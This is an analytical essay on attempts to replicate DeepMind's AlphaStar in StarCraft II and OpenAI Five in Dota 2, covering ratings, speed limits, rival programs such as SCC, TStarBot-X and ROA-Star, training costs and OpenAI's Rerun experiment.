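Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, called AlphaStar's result essentially superhuman. Dave Churchill of Memorial University of Newfoundland, who also reviewed the paper, disagreed. In Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, he called AlphaStar the strongest AI system for any StarCraft game but "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level".

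The ratings support Churchill. On average, AlphaStar ranked in the top 0.15% of 90,000 players on one regional server, so about 135 people there could have been at its level or above. When Vinyals and colleagues checked their rating method on the latest 200 matches of TLO, a professional but not a champion, they got 6,334 MMR, higher than AlphaStar's rating with any race. By their formula, AlphaStar would beat a player with that rating about 46% of the time as Protoss, 31% as Terran and 19% as Zerg.

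DeepMind reported no series against the world's best player, but AlphaStar did play informal games. Digital Trends' *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google's DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II* describes computers at Blizzard's convention where any attendee could play it. An anonymous poster in the forum thread *Trap vs Serral Finals Dreamhack last chance* claims that AlphaStar beat the leading professional Serral 3–0. An unsourced forum post is poor evidence, and even a real 3–0 in casual games would be little guide to the result of a prepared match.

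The recorded games also contain mistakes that a champion would be unlikely to make. In *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, Liu (2021) reviewed all 90 games played by the final version. Four of its 29 losses were to the cannon rush, an attack in which a Protoss player secretly builds near the enemy base and advances with defensive cannons. AlphaStar beat this tactic in other games, and Blizzard's *Watch the DeepMind* describes an agent that could already defend against it in 2018. In one of the losses, the opponent changed the usual pattern by placing two supporting buildings in a narrow space with a cannon between them. AlphaStar's workers split up to attack them and failed to stop the cannon.

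In another game, AlphaStar sent its army back and forth for minutes under attack from invisible units and never built the unit that would have revealed them. Elsewhere it spent about five minutes trying to put buildings where the rules do not allow them. Liu found that in 28 of its 30 Zerg games, AlphaStar built a second base early and then attacked with a unit called the Ravager.

A predictable style is only a small disadvantage on an anonymous ladder, where an opponent may meet the program once and not recognise it. In a long series, a professional could study it and prepare. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test did not directly measure how well AlphaStar would hold up under repeated play. It is therefore accurate to call the final version "Grandmaster level" but not "superhuman".

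### The dispute over speed and precision

DeepMind argued in January that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. Its agents averaged 277 actions per minute (APM), compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. A few days later, DeepMind clarified that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

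Average actions per minute (APM) don't show when a player is busiest. Korzekwa found that MaNa's busiest moments came early in the game and consisted mostly of switching between groups of units without giving orders, while AlphaStar's came in battle. In the matches against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged over 400 APM for five seconds of combat on 14 occasions. In 15 games between human professionals, combat peaks were usually 200–350 APM, and one player won with a peak of 215. Korzekwa had to judge by eye which moments counted as combat, but the difference is large enough to suggest that speed substantially influenced the January matches.

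DeepMind then limited the final version to 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 per minute. The game's own APM measure can count one of these actions as up to three, so the cap allows at most 792 APM. TLO said that AlphaStar's control was excellent but not beyond what a human could theoretically achieve, and that it now missed things when several happened at once. He helped set the limits and is one of the paper's authors, so his view is informed but not independent. MaNa thought the new limits made for compelling games, and he could still spot weaknesses in AlphaStar's play.

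Liu was not satisfied. In the Protoss games, AlphaStar's raw actions per minute (APM) were lower than its opponents' (200 against 247), but its effective APM, which excludes redundant clicks, was higher (182 against 154). Excluding camera movements as well, Liu estimated the effective figures at about 124 against 78. AlphaStar also never clicks on the wrong unit and does not have to move a mouse across the screen.

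According to the published methods, AlphaStar's camera view limits the targets of only some actions, such as constructing buildings, and AlphaStar can select its own units anywhere on the map. Vinyals and colleagues thought that it did not exploit this in practice. However, Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar could not act outside its camera view.

One of DeepMind's experiments suggests that speed was not the main source of AlphaStar's strength. Halving the limit on actions lowered the agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,536, while removing the limit lowered it to 1,392, perhaps because the agent then focused on fine control instead of strategy during training. But the opponents were other AI agents with equally precise control, so the experiment did not measure how much precision helped against people.

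### What DeepMind published and what it kept

The paper came with pseudocode for the imitation, reinforcement learning and league stages, and a file giving the network's architecture and hyperparameters. DeepMind also released recordings and raw data from all 360 online games, which tested AlphaStar at three stages of training. The human games and the software for connecting a program to StarCraft II were already public. But Liu notes that this software did not gain the direct unit commands AlphaStar uses until September 2019, shortly before the paper came out.

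The paper's availability statement lists neither the full training code nor the trained agents. A rival would have to write software to coordinate 12 agents and 192,000 simultaneous games, and work out smaller details too. For example, Liu notes that the public software does not list which actions each type of unit can perform. Tacit knowledge matters in this kind of practical work, though none of it appears to involve a secret principle. Four of the paper's authors also filed a provisional patent application on its contents.

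Nobody outside DeepMind can play a new program against AlphaStar without the trained agents, so rivals have to compare their programs with it indirectly, through results against human players.

### What a rival would have to reproduce

A program that beats a professional with one race on one map, while seeing all visible units at once, has at most matched the January version. To match the final version, a program must reach Grandmaster level with all three races on several maps, using a similar camera and taking no more than 22 actions in five seconds. Replicating AlphaStar would also require rebuilding the league at roughly the original scale.

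Vinyals and colleagues wrote that it should be relatively easy to repeat their test conditions, provided the program stays anonymous. But they had Blizzard's help, including a system for recruiting willing opponents on the official server. A rival without that help would probably have to hire professionals for a series of matches. Those players would know they were facing a program and could adapt to it from game to game, making the test harder in that respect than the one AlphaStar's final version faced.

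## The groups that tried to match AlphaStar

Three Chinese companies made serious attempts to match AlphaStar between 2019 and 2023. The Beijing company inspir.ai built SCC, SenseTime built DI-star, and Tencent built TStarBot-X and then ROA-Star. SCC beat two professionals in June 2020, a year and a half after AlphaStar's first wins, and ROA-Star was later competitive against four. But all these teams worked on a smaller task than the one AlphaStar's final version was built for, usually one race on one map.

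### SCC

inspir.ai began work on SCC, short for StarCraft Commander, when DeepMind had published only its January 2019 announcement. Wang, Song and colleagues (2021), in *SCC*, took the main ideas from that announcement and worked out the network and training methods through their own experiments. In December 2019, about six weeks after DeepMind's paper on the final version, the company offered visitors to the NeurIPS machine-learning conference games against SCC. Wang and Peng (2019), in *SCC*, a summary of that demonstration, claimed a "competitive human level".

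Like AlphaStar, SCC first learned by imitating human players and then trained in a league. Its league games were all Terran against Terran, on a map called Triton. Each agent learned from about 1,000 simultaneous games and 800 steps of play per second, compared with AlphaStar's 16,000 games and 50,000 steps. The longest any agent trained was 58 days.

The team also found that a network could learn to imitate human players from surprisingly few recorded games. A network trained on 4,638 human games won just over 70% of its games against the strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat, about the same rate as a network trained on 105,034 games. Larger training batches, followed by extra training on 3,458 wins by strong players, raised the win rate to 97%.

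During league training, SCC played five games against each of four ranked players, from Diamond level to Grandmaster. It won every match and 17 of the 20 games, losing one to a Master player and two to a Grandmaster. On 21 June 2020, it beat the professional champions TIME and TooDming 2–0 each. Against TIME it built many Vikings, Terran aircraft that can also land and walk, and used them on the ground. People rarely do this, but some players began to copy it. Four games are not much evidence, because a program that wins only half its games against such opponents would win four in a row one time in sixteen.

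Nothing limited SCC's speed except its computing delay of about 100 milliseconds and the pauses it chose between actions. During training, its average speed rose from 250 to about 400 APM, with peaks below 1,000. Wang and colleagues call this comparable to top human players. That is true of the average, since MaNa averaged 390 against AlphaStar, but an average doesn't show how fast a player acts in battle, as the dispute over AlphaStar's own speed showed.

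### TStarBot-X

Tencent was working on StarCraft II before AlphaStar appeared. Its 2018 programs, the TStarBots, used hand-written rules or bundles of ready-made actions, and they beat the game's built-in cheating opponents. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) describe a successor that chose its actions much as AlphaStar did. They trained it as Zerg against Zerg on the map Kairos Junction for 57 days, using 144 Nvidia V100 graphics processors and 13,440 ordinary processor cores. Its network had 20 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, compared with AlphaStar's 139 million.

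TStarBot-X beat one Grandmaster 7–0 over two dates (3–0 and 4–0) and another 4–1. It also beat two Master players 11–0 and 13–0, but both normally play other races and had to play Zerg for the test, much as TLO had to play Protoss against AlphaStar. The Grandmaster who won a game said the program was poor at multitasking and at coping with an opponent who multitasked.

Tencent's program was slower than AlphaStar's Zerg agent, averaging 232 actions per minute with a peak of 609, compared with 259 and 1,192. But it did not have to use a camera, so it saw all visible units at once, like AlphaStar's January version. The results show that it could beat Grandmasters on one map, but they do not establish its level against professionals, because none of its opponents was a named professional. Tencent released the code and the trained networks.

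### DI-star and mini-AlphaStar

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar*, wrote a small version of AlphaStar from DeepMind's paper and pseudocode. They kept the design but made the settings much smaller so that other researchers could work with it. They had no stated aim of reaching AlphaStar's level of play, so this was not a serious attempt to match it. Their work shows that outsiders could turn the published description into a program within about 18 months. Their abstract overstates the original result, because it gives AlphaStar a 99.8% win rate against Grandmasters, when AlphaStar had placed above 99.8% of all ranked players.

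DI-star is harder to judge because SenseTime's announcement gives no scores, opponents' names or speed limits. SenseTime (2022) said the program had reached parity with top professionals after five weeks of training and 100 million games, about four times as many games as TStarBot-X's league played in 57 days. The announcement quotes Zhou Hang, an eight-time Chinese StarCraft II champion, who compared DI-star's level to that of professionals, but he also led technical research in the division that built the program.

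SenseTime released DI-star's training code and some trained agents. According to the project description on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, the first of these agents played only Zerg against Zerg. Anyone who owns the game can play against the agents, so a professional could check SenseTime's claim, at least for that match-up.

### ROA-Star

Tencent's second attempt, published in 2023, is the best evidence of how close the rivals came. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues describe ROA-Star, a Protoss program designed to fix two weaknesses they saw in AlphaStar. Two of the researchers had also worked on TStarBot-X.

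One weakness was in the exploiters. Huang and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar's league on their own machines and found that its exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. An exploiter that restarts from the imitation policy has to find a winning strategy among a huge number of possibilities, against an opponent that has been improving for weeks. ROA-Star narrows the search by giving most exploiters a goal. The goal is a plan *z* from a human game, like those that AlphaStar's main agents followed, and it stays fixed until the exploiter's next restart. There are two kinds of these goal-conditioned exploiters:

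- An exploitative exploiter starts as a copy of the current main agent and receives a plan with which the main agent wins often. It already plays well, so it can spend its training on refining its control of units.
- An explorative exploiter starts from the imitation policy and receives a plan that the main agent carries out badly. It looks for strategies that the main agent has neglected.

At each restart, an exploiter has a 30% chance of becoming exploitative and a 50% chance of becoming explorative. Otherwise it trains without a goal, as AlphaStar's exploiters did.

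Getting an agent to follow an unfamiliar plan was difficult. AlphaStar's reward measured how closely the agent's build order resembled the human's, so an agent could earn much of the reward by making the common units and leaving out the crucial building. ROA-Star instead gives explorative exploiters credit only up to the first mistake. If the plan is A, B, C, D and the agent builds A, B, D, it gets credit only for A and B, and an extra training term pushes it towards building C next. Huang and colleagues tested this on six difficult plans. Agents that had completed every earlier item got the last one right 50–80% of the time, compared with 0% under AlphaStar's reward.

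The other weakness was scouting. Huang and colleagues thought that AlphaStar rarely looked for what its opponent was doing, which left it open to surprises such as the cannon rush. They trained a separate network on human games to guess what the opponent had hidden, such as the number of each type of building. The error of its guesses at time *t* is the cross-entropy

*H*(*t*) = −Σ *yᵢ* log *Pᵢ*,

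where *Pᵢ* is the probability the network gives to a possible answer and *yᵢ* is 1 if that answer is true and 0 if not. Every 30 seconds, the agent earns

scouting reward = max(*H*(*t*) − *H*(*t*_min), 0),

where *t*_min is the moment in the next 30 seconds when the error is lowest. Suppose the network gives a 25% chance to the fact that the opponent has a hidden aircraft factory. The agent sends a unit to look around, and the estimate rises to 50%. The error on that item falls from 1.39 to 0.69, so the agent earns 0.69. It loses nothing when the error grows, because the opponent's position naturally becomes harder to guess as the game goes on. In a shorter experiment, adding the prediction network and this reward to the copy of AlphaStar raised its win rate against one Stalker-based strategy from 22% to 52%.

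After ten days of training on the same hardware, ROA-Star's main agent won an average of 84% of its games against all the agents in both leagues, while the main agent of the AlphaStar copy won 70%. Against their hardest opponents, ROA-Star won 44% of its games and the copy won 1%. The copy had far less computing power than the original AlphaStar, so this comparison does not show that ROA-Star would beat the original.

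### ROA-Star against professionals

Huang and colleagues then invited three professionals, Jieshi, Cyan and MacSed, to play 20 games each, in two sessions of ten a week apart. The players could study recordings of their games during the breaks. Finally, herO, then the world's second-ranked Protoss player, played two best-of-three matches against ROA-Star, which won the first 2–0 and lost the second 1–2.

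ROA-Star won 35 of its 65 games against the four players, or 54%, which is consistent with a long-run win rate of about 42% to 65%. A program exactly as good as these opponents would win at least 35 of 65 games about 31% of the time. The games therefore support the claim that ROA-Star played at a professional level, but they are too few to show that it was better than the professionals, so they don't justify Huang and colleagues' description of it as "superhuman".

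ROA-Star took an early lead against every opponent, but its win rate fell as they learned how it played. It finished level at 10–10 with Jieshi and MacSed after leading them early on, so it must have lost most of the remaining games. Huang and colleagues argue that nobody found a strategy that beat it consistently. A longer series might have shown whether the players were getting closer to finding one.

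The paper also claims that ROA-Star used "orders of magnitude less resources" than AlphaStar. Its own table compares the two for a single agent:

| Per agent | AlphaStar | ROA-Star | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner steps per second | 50,000 | 11,000 | 4.5 |
| Simultaneous games | 16,000 | 2,400 | 6.7 |
| Ordinary processor cores | 4,100 | 4,600 | 0.9 |

ROA-Star had four agents and AlphaStar had twelve, so the difference between the whole leagues is three times the difference per agent. In total, ROA-Star processed about 14 times fewer steps per second and ran 20 times fewer simultaneous games. Much of that reduction came from training one race instead of three.

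### How close the rivals came

| | SCC | TStarBot-X | DI-star | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Shown December 2019, played professionals June 2020, paper 2021 | Paper 2020 | Announced June 2022 | Paper 2023 |
| Race and map | Terran against Terran, Triton | Zerg against Zerg, Kairos Junction | Zerg against Zerg (first released agents), no map announced | Protoss against Protoss, Kairos Junction |
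| Training | 58 days, about 1,000 simultaneous games per agent | 57 days, 144 GPUs and 6,720 simultaneous games in all | Five weeks, 100 million games | 50 days, 64 GPUs and 2,400 simultaneous games per agent |
| Speed | No cap, average about 400 APM, peak below 1,000 | Average 232 APM, peak 609 | None announced | At least 130 milliseconds between actions, average below 240 APM, peak below 800 |
| Strongest opponents | Professionals: TIME 2–0, TooDming 2–0 | Grandmasters: 7–0, 4–1 | "Parity" with professionals, no scores | Professionals: herO 3–2, Jieshi 10–10, Cyan 12–8, MacSed 10–10 |

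SCC came close to matching AlphaStar's January version. Like that version, it played one race on one map and beat two professionals. But SCC averaged about 400 actions per minute, compared with 277 for the January version, so the conditions were not quite the same. Huang and colleagues say that SCC acted much faster than humans.

ROA-Star has a better claim to have matched the January version of AlphaStar. It was slower on average than that version, and its test was harder in one important way: its opponents had 20 games to look for weaknesses, while TLO and MaNa met a different agent in every game. Its results are less one-sided than AlphaStar's 10–1, but AlphaStar never faced a comparable series. A rival therefore seems to have publicly matched the January version by 2023.

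None of these programs matched AlphaStar's final version. DeepMind described its test of that version as the full game under "professionally approved conditions", and the test covered three races, four maps and a camera view. SCC showed some ability outside its league training, winning 96–100% of its games against the strongest cheating built-in opponent, even when that opponent played another race or the map was new to SCC. However, those wins are weak evidence of how SCC would do against people in those conditions.

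The rivals also could not repeat AlphaStar's test. The SCC, TStarBot-X and ROA-Star papers all report that their teams had no access to Battle.net, Blizzard's official online service, and Han and colleagues explain that connecting a program to its ranking requires Blizzard's permission. So even a program as strong as AlphaStar could not have earned an official Grandmaster rank without Blizzard's help. This obstacle was unrelated to the difficulty of the game or to anything DeepMind kept secret.

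### Why a smaller copy of the league failed

The best evidence that AlphaStar was hard to match comes from an experiment at Tencent. Before adding their own ideas, Han and colleagues built what they call a faithful copy of AlphaStar's league, with one main agent and four exploiters. Their system processed training data at 1/30 of AlphaStar's rate. It also used each piece of data about five times, compared with twice for AlphaStar, so it gathered new data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate.

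The copy kept improving but learned very little variety. In several repeated runs, its main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, the Zergling Rush or the Roach Push. Han and colleagues suspect that the agents explored too little.

The time needed to train exploiters helps explain why. A main exploiter in AlphaStar could train for up to four billion steps before it restarted, which took about a day on DeepMind's machines. At Tencent, the same number of steps would have taken more than ten days, so an exploiter could have finished at most five such rounds in the 57-day run. When the team shortened the rounds, the exploiters were too weak to catch up with the main agent, and playing weak exploiters does little to make a main agent learn new defences.

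Han and colleagues made three changes. Some exploiters started from networks trained to imitate particular human strategies, and an exploiter could continue from an earlier exploiter that still won 20–50% of its games against the main agent, instead of starting again. The team also wrote a few rules into the main agent's training, such as preparing anti-aircraft units after seeing enemy aircraft. For the last 15 days, they added a penalty that kept the main agent close to its version from about 12 hours earlier, and it then improved noticeably faster. In week-long comparisons, the league with all three changes was clearly stronger than the copy.

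The other two teams also found that AlphaStar's exploiters fell behind. Wang and colleagues noticed that exploiters starting from the imitation policy took longer and longer to train as SCC's league grew stronger. They branched new agents off from the current main agent and rewarded them for following a particular plan, much as ROA-Star later did with its exploitative exploiters. All three teams had less computing power than DeepMind, and all fixed the problem by giving exploiters a better start or a narrower task. Tencent's two teams shared members, but inspir.ai's appears to have worked independently.

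This suggests that DeepMind's method depended on DeepMind's scale, but it does not show that professional-level play requires that scale. SCC beat professionals even though each of its agents learned from about 800 fresh steps per second, compared with about 1,400 for TStarBot-X's main agent. Rivals with smaller budgets could reach a high level, but they had to invent part of the method.

There are two reasons for caution about the failed copy. First, apart from the difference in computing power, it had a smaller network than AlphaStar, played only one race and started from a weaker imitation agent. AlphaStar's imitation agents had reached Diamond level, while Tencent's sometimes lost to players one league lower. Second, an agent can play narrowly and still be strong. Han and colleagues found that AlphaStar built its army from only four types of unit in its games of Zerg against Zerg, yet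 it reached Grandmaster.

Matching AlphaStar also took know-how that was not written down. Han and colleagues complain that DeepMind's paper contains very little about imitation learning, which they found needed a lot of care. Recordings of human games are full of pauses and general-purpose clicks, which can mean "attack this" or "gather here" depending on the target. The team had to translate these clicks into separate commands, show the network fewer pauses and clicks, and show it rare actions more often. Changing how often each action appeared raised the network's win rate against the strongest non-cheating built-in opponent from 68% to 85%.

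This resembles the short wire in Collins's laser. But the laser builders needed contact with someone who had a working laser, while Tencent found its solution through experiments within about a year of DeepMind's paper. Experimenting is easier with software because a team can rerun the program and measure whether a change helped. The missing details meant that rivals needed more time and computing power, but did not stop them. Nobody outside DeepMind has reported running the whole method at its original scale, so it is unclear whether a team with the same machines could reproduce the result from the published description alone.

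### A change of aim

By 2023, DeepMind was using StarCraft II for a different kind of research. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) studied how well a program can learn from recorded games alone. Training without playing matters for tasks in which trial and error is dangerous. It also makes StarCraft II research much cheaper, since running the game is a large part of the cost.

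The programs learned from 1.4 million human games and had to play all three races on ten maps. The best one reached an Elo rating of 1,578, on a scale where the strongest non-cheating built-in opponent is set at 1,000. AlphaStar's final version scored 2,968, so by the standard Elo formula, the best of these programs would beat it in about one game in 3,000. Mathieu and colleagues note that AlphaStar used several orders of magnitude more computing power, and they were not trying to match it.

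Their work did make some of AlphaStar's know-how public. They call building a strong StarCraft II program "a massive engineering endeavor", and they released a well-tuned imitation agent and the code that prepares the recordings. They had also improved on DeepMind's earlier methods, so some of what DeepMind knew in 2019, and rivals did not, was not the best approach. Their basic imitation agent scored 1,380, compared with 1,171 for the version of AlphaStar's imitation agent that played all three races. Removing the network's memory raised the imitation agent's win rate against that built-in opponent from 70% to 84%.

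Researchers have since used the game to test language models, and their programs play at a much lower level. The built-in opponents have ten levels, of which the top three cheat:

- Wu and Hu (2025), in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, gave older GPT models a memory of successful games. The best results were 75% wins at level 5 and 30% at level 6.
- Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II*, trained a language model to predict the state of the game five seconds ahead. Using these predictions to revise decisions raised the win rate by 30, 15 and 30 percentage points at levels 5, 6 and 7.
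- Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-Star*, let OpenAI's GPT-6 make long-term plans while a faster model chose the actions. The system won all four of its games at levels 5 to 7, for an average of $3.71 per game, and lost its one game at level 8.

In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave AI coding agents a description of the game, a raw interface and an empty file. Each agent had to write a program that could play without further help from a language model. The agent designed its own experiments and decided when to stop. Huang and Xiao then tested the finished program in 16 games on maps and starting conditions the agent had not seen.

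At the top cheating level, the three programs written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 16, 5 and 12 of their 16 games each, while those by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 won none. The best Astra program also won 59 of 60 games across all ten levels. But programs Astra had developed against the strongest non-cheating opponent won at most one game in six at the top level, so their success against that opponent did not carry over to a stronger one.

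SCC had already beaten the top cheating opponent almost every time in 2021, so the advance is in cost and labour. A coding agent now does in one session, without human recordings or a league, what used to take a research team. This could eventually make another attempt on AlphaStar much cheaper. Beating a professional, who can watch a recording and change strategy before the next game, is still much harder than beating a built-in opponent. All four of these papers score their programs only against built-in opponents, so they give no direct evidence of how the programs would do against professionals.

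### The five questions applied to AlphaStar

1. What did DeepMind achieve? It achieved two results of different difficulty. ROA-Star has matched the January wins over professionals, but no program described here has matched the final version's Grandmaster level with all three races.

2. Who tried, and how did it end? Three companies made four serious attempts, and at least two of the programs competed with professionals. If one counted all four as failures at the full task, the 95% upper bound on the chance of success per attempt would be 53%, which rules out very little. Even that is too generous a use of the data, since the teams did not attempt the full task.

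3. What does an attempt cost? At an assumed $1 per GPU-hour and one cent per ordinary core-hour, the main training run cost about $0.4 million for TStarBot-X and $0.5 million for ROA-Star, compared with $3.8 million for AlphaStar at similar prices. Both Tencent teams also spent about another month of computing at full scale on comparison runs. These sums are affordable for a large company but not for most university groups, and they cover only one race.

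4. What did DeepMind publish, and what did it withhold? It published the method but not the full training code, so rivals had to work out practical details, especially for imitation learning and for smaller leagues. They managed this in a year or two, which is evidence against a lasting secret.

5. What would a second success earn? Probably little more than a partial one. SCC and ROA-Star earned places at leading conferences with one race each. Adding the other two would have roughly tripled the training cost, and without Blizzard's help the teams still could not have claimed an official Grandmaster rank.

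## OpenAI Five and what followed it in Dota 2 and similar games

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0. AlphaStar never won a comparable match in StarCraft II. OpenAI then trained a second program from scratch, using what it had learned from the first. This experiment, called Rerun, is a rare measurement of how much less compute a result takes once someone knows how to get it.

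### A known algorithm at a very large scale

OpenAI Five learned through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI researchers published in 2017. Berner and colleagues considered several other algorithms early in the project, and PPO was the first to show any progress.

PPO limits how much one round of training can change the policy. Let *r* be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Let *A* be the action's advantage, an estimate of how much better it turned out than the program expected. PPO maximises the average of

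min(*r*·*A*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·*A*),

where the clip function replaces *r* with the nearest value between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. OpenAI set ε to 0.2. If a good action had a 10% probability under the old policy, the program gains nothing by raising it above 12% in that round, so a few lucky games cannot overturn its strategy.

The unusual part of the training was its scale. Each update used one to three million steps of play. Between 480 and 1,536 GPUs calculated the updates, a similar number chose actions in the training games, and 80,000 to 172,800 ordinary processors ran the games.

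A single neural network with 159 million parameters played all five heroes. The network was recurrent, so it carried a memory from one step to the next. Each hero had its own copy of the network with its own memory, and an extra input identified the hero. The network received about 16,000 numbers describing everything the team could see, rather than a picture of the screen. A human has to click around the map and through menus to find the same information. Producing images for every training game would have required many times more computation.

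Winning earned each hero 5 points, and there were many other rewards. Destroying one of the enemy's barracks earned 6 points, each unit of gold earned 0.006, and a hero lost 1 point for dying. To stop the late game from dominating, the team multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played, so after half an hour destroying a barracks earned 1.3 points. It also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's, because anything that helps one side hurts the other.

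Rewarding heroes separately can make them selfish, while sharing every reward makes it hard to tell whose action earned it. OpenAI balanced the two with a setting called team spirit, τ. If a hero earns ρ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

(1 − τ)·ρ + τ·ρ̄.

If one hero earns 10 points and the other four earn none, setting τ to 0.3 gives the first hero 7.6 points and the others 0.6 each. With τ at 1, all five receive 2. The team raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training, so the heroes learned first to fight and then to work together. In small experiments, low values of τ worked best at the very start of training.

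OpenAI Five's self-play was simpler than AlphaStar's league and had no exploiters. The program played 20% of its games against past versions of itself, more often those it did not reliably beat. OpenAI added variety by randomising the game. For example, a powerful monster called Roshan killed any untrained hero that approached it, so the program could have learned to always stay away. OpenAI gave Roshan a random amount of health in each training game, which sometimes made it easy to kill. The only human game data in the system were statistics on which items players usually buy, which the team used to vary the heroes' equipment.

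### Changing the program without starting again

Training ran from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. During that time, Valve, the maker of Dota 2, released new versions with new items and an altered map, and OpenAI gave the program more information and more actions. Restarting training after each change would have been too expensive, so the team developed techniques it called "surgery" to adapt the trained network instead.

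Suppose the team wants to add 20 numbers to the 100 that one layer of the network passes to the next. The added numbers start random, but the next layer multiplies them by zero, so the larger network behaves exactly like the old one. Training then changes those zeros if the extra numbers are useful. This did not work when the team doubled the size of the network's memory in August 2018, because the memory feeds back into itself. The team instead started the new connections at small random values.

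New actions needed more care. When OpenAI first let the program control "buyback", which revives a dead hero for gold, the program used it badly and then adapted its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused buyback. The team solved this by introducing such changes in a few training games and gradually extending them to all.

OpenAI performed more than twenty surgeries in ten months. One of the updates came only eight days before the match against OG.

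### The record against people

OpenAI Five lost to professionals several times before it began to win:

| Date | Opponents | Games won–lost |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 |
| August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese veterans | 0–2 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
| April 2019 | OG | 2–0 |

The run of 12 wins is much better evidence than the two games against OG, which prove little on their own. A program that won 78% of such games would win 12 in a row only about one time in twenty. However, the program was improving throughout, and five of the 12 games used preset or identical line-ups of heroes.

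From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five, which won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. In 3,140 of those wins, the human team had abandoned the game, sometimes right after choosing heroes. OpenAI Five won 99.0% of the remaining games.

Of the 3,193 teams that took part, 29 beat OpenAI Five, and they won 42 games between them, so 13 of the wins came from teams that had already beaten it. If every team had played two or three games with a 0.6% chance of winning each, the expected number of repeat wins would have been less than one. The successful teams therefore either were much stronger than the rest or had found something that worked more than once. Berner and colleagues do not report what these teams did, so it is unclear whether a professional team with a few weeks to practise could have beaten the program regularly.

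All these results come from a restricted form of the game. Besides limiting the game to 17 heroes, OpenAI removed items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules controlled which items the program bought and carried, which abilities it improved, and how it used the courier that delivers items. These rules made the program's task easier but probably also limited how well it could play.

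OpenAI Five reacted to new events in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with about 250 for a typical person in a laboratory test. Berner and colleagues could not find reliable figures for professionals, so the size of this advantage is hard to judge. It is fair to call OpenAI Five superhuman at the restricted game, but its level at full Dota 2 is unknown.

### Rerun: how much of the cost was search

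OpenAI Five had used 820 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of computing by the time OpenAI switched it off, 770 of them before the match against OG. Rerun, a second training run, began on 18 May 2019 with an untrained network but used the final version of the code, the game and the network design. The team changed only four settings during training, following a simplified schedule based on what it had learned from the first run.

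Training Rerun took two months and 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days of compute. (The paper gives the end date as both 12 June and 12 July, but only July fits the two months.) By the end, Rerun was winning over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. It was still improving, but OpenAI stopped the training because the goal was only to check that its final code could reproduce the result.

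Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days of computing, 18% of the 820 used for the original. The difference, about 670 petaflop/s-days, went on work that a team starting with the final set-up could skip. Some of it was search, such as trying out settings and abandoning changes that failed, and some was learning older versions of Dota 2 and adapting to new ones. The published figures do not separate the two.

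The true share of avoidable work may be larger. Rerun had already passed OpenAI Five's level when its training stopped, so matching that level would have taken less compute. The 820 figure also leaves out separate experiments and all the compute OpenAI used before it last restarted training from scratch.

There are two reasons not to apply the 18% directly to a rival. Berner and colleagues report no games between Rerun and people, and a program can beat one opponent by exploiting weaknesses that humans do not share. More importantly, the same team ran both projects with the same software, which an outsider with only the paper would first have to write and get working.

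Even OpenAI ran into a new problem when it tried to repeat its own work. In Dota 2, the Divine Rapier is a valuable item that drops when its owner dies, and an enemy can pick it up. The new agents got worse when they began to use it, but kept improving when the team repeated the run without it. The original program had not had this trouble, perhaps because OpenAI introduced the Rapier only after raising team spirit to 1. Nobody had noticed before then that the order of these steps might matter. It was a hidden detail like the short wire in Collins's laser, but OpenAI found it through its own experiment and published it.

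Some of the original set-up also turned out to be unnecessary. OpenAI had penalised heroes for leaving assigned areas of the map, to stop all five from crowding together. A later test showed that this made little difference.

The petaflop/s-day figures cover only the GPUs that updated the network, which accounted for about 30% of the money spent. The total cost can be estimated with the prices assumed for AlphaStar's rivals, $1 per GPU-hour and one cent per CPU core-hour. Rerun used 1,024 GPUs and 51,200 CPUs for about 55 days, for an estimated total of $2 million. The estimate for the original run is between $8 million and $20 million, depending on how many machines were running at a time.

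A rival could also spend less by training on fewer machines for longer. From experiments at one-eighth of Rerun's scale, Berner and colleagues estimated that training at that scale would take about five months to reach the same level. They suspected it would take longer in practice, because the benefit of large scale seemed to grow as the program improved. At the assumed prices, five months would cost roughly $0.7 million, not far above what Tencent spent on each of its StarCraft II runs.

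### Dota 2 after 2019

Dota 2 includes an interface for writing bots. A bot can issue orders and read whatever its team can see, which excludes anything hidden by the fog of war. OpenAI wrote a simple bot with hand-written rules that could beat beginners but not experienced amateurs.

Training a strong program requires running a huge number of games, and OpenAI found that the interface was a bottleneck because reading the game's state through it was somewhat slow. Valve added a method that delivered all the information at once. OpenAI also used a debugger to load its own software into the game, so that computers elsewhere on the network could control it. A rival without Valve's help could presumably still train a program, since OpenAI began with the slower method, but it would need more processors for the same amount of play.

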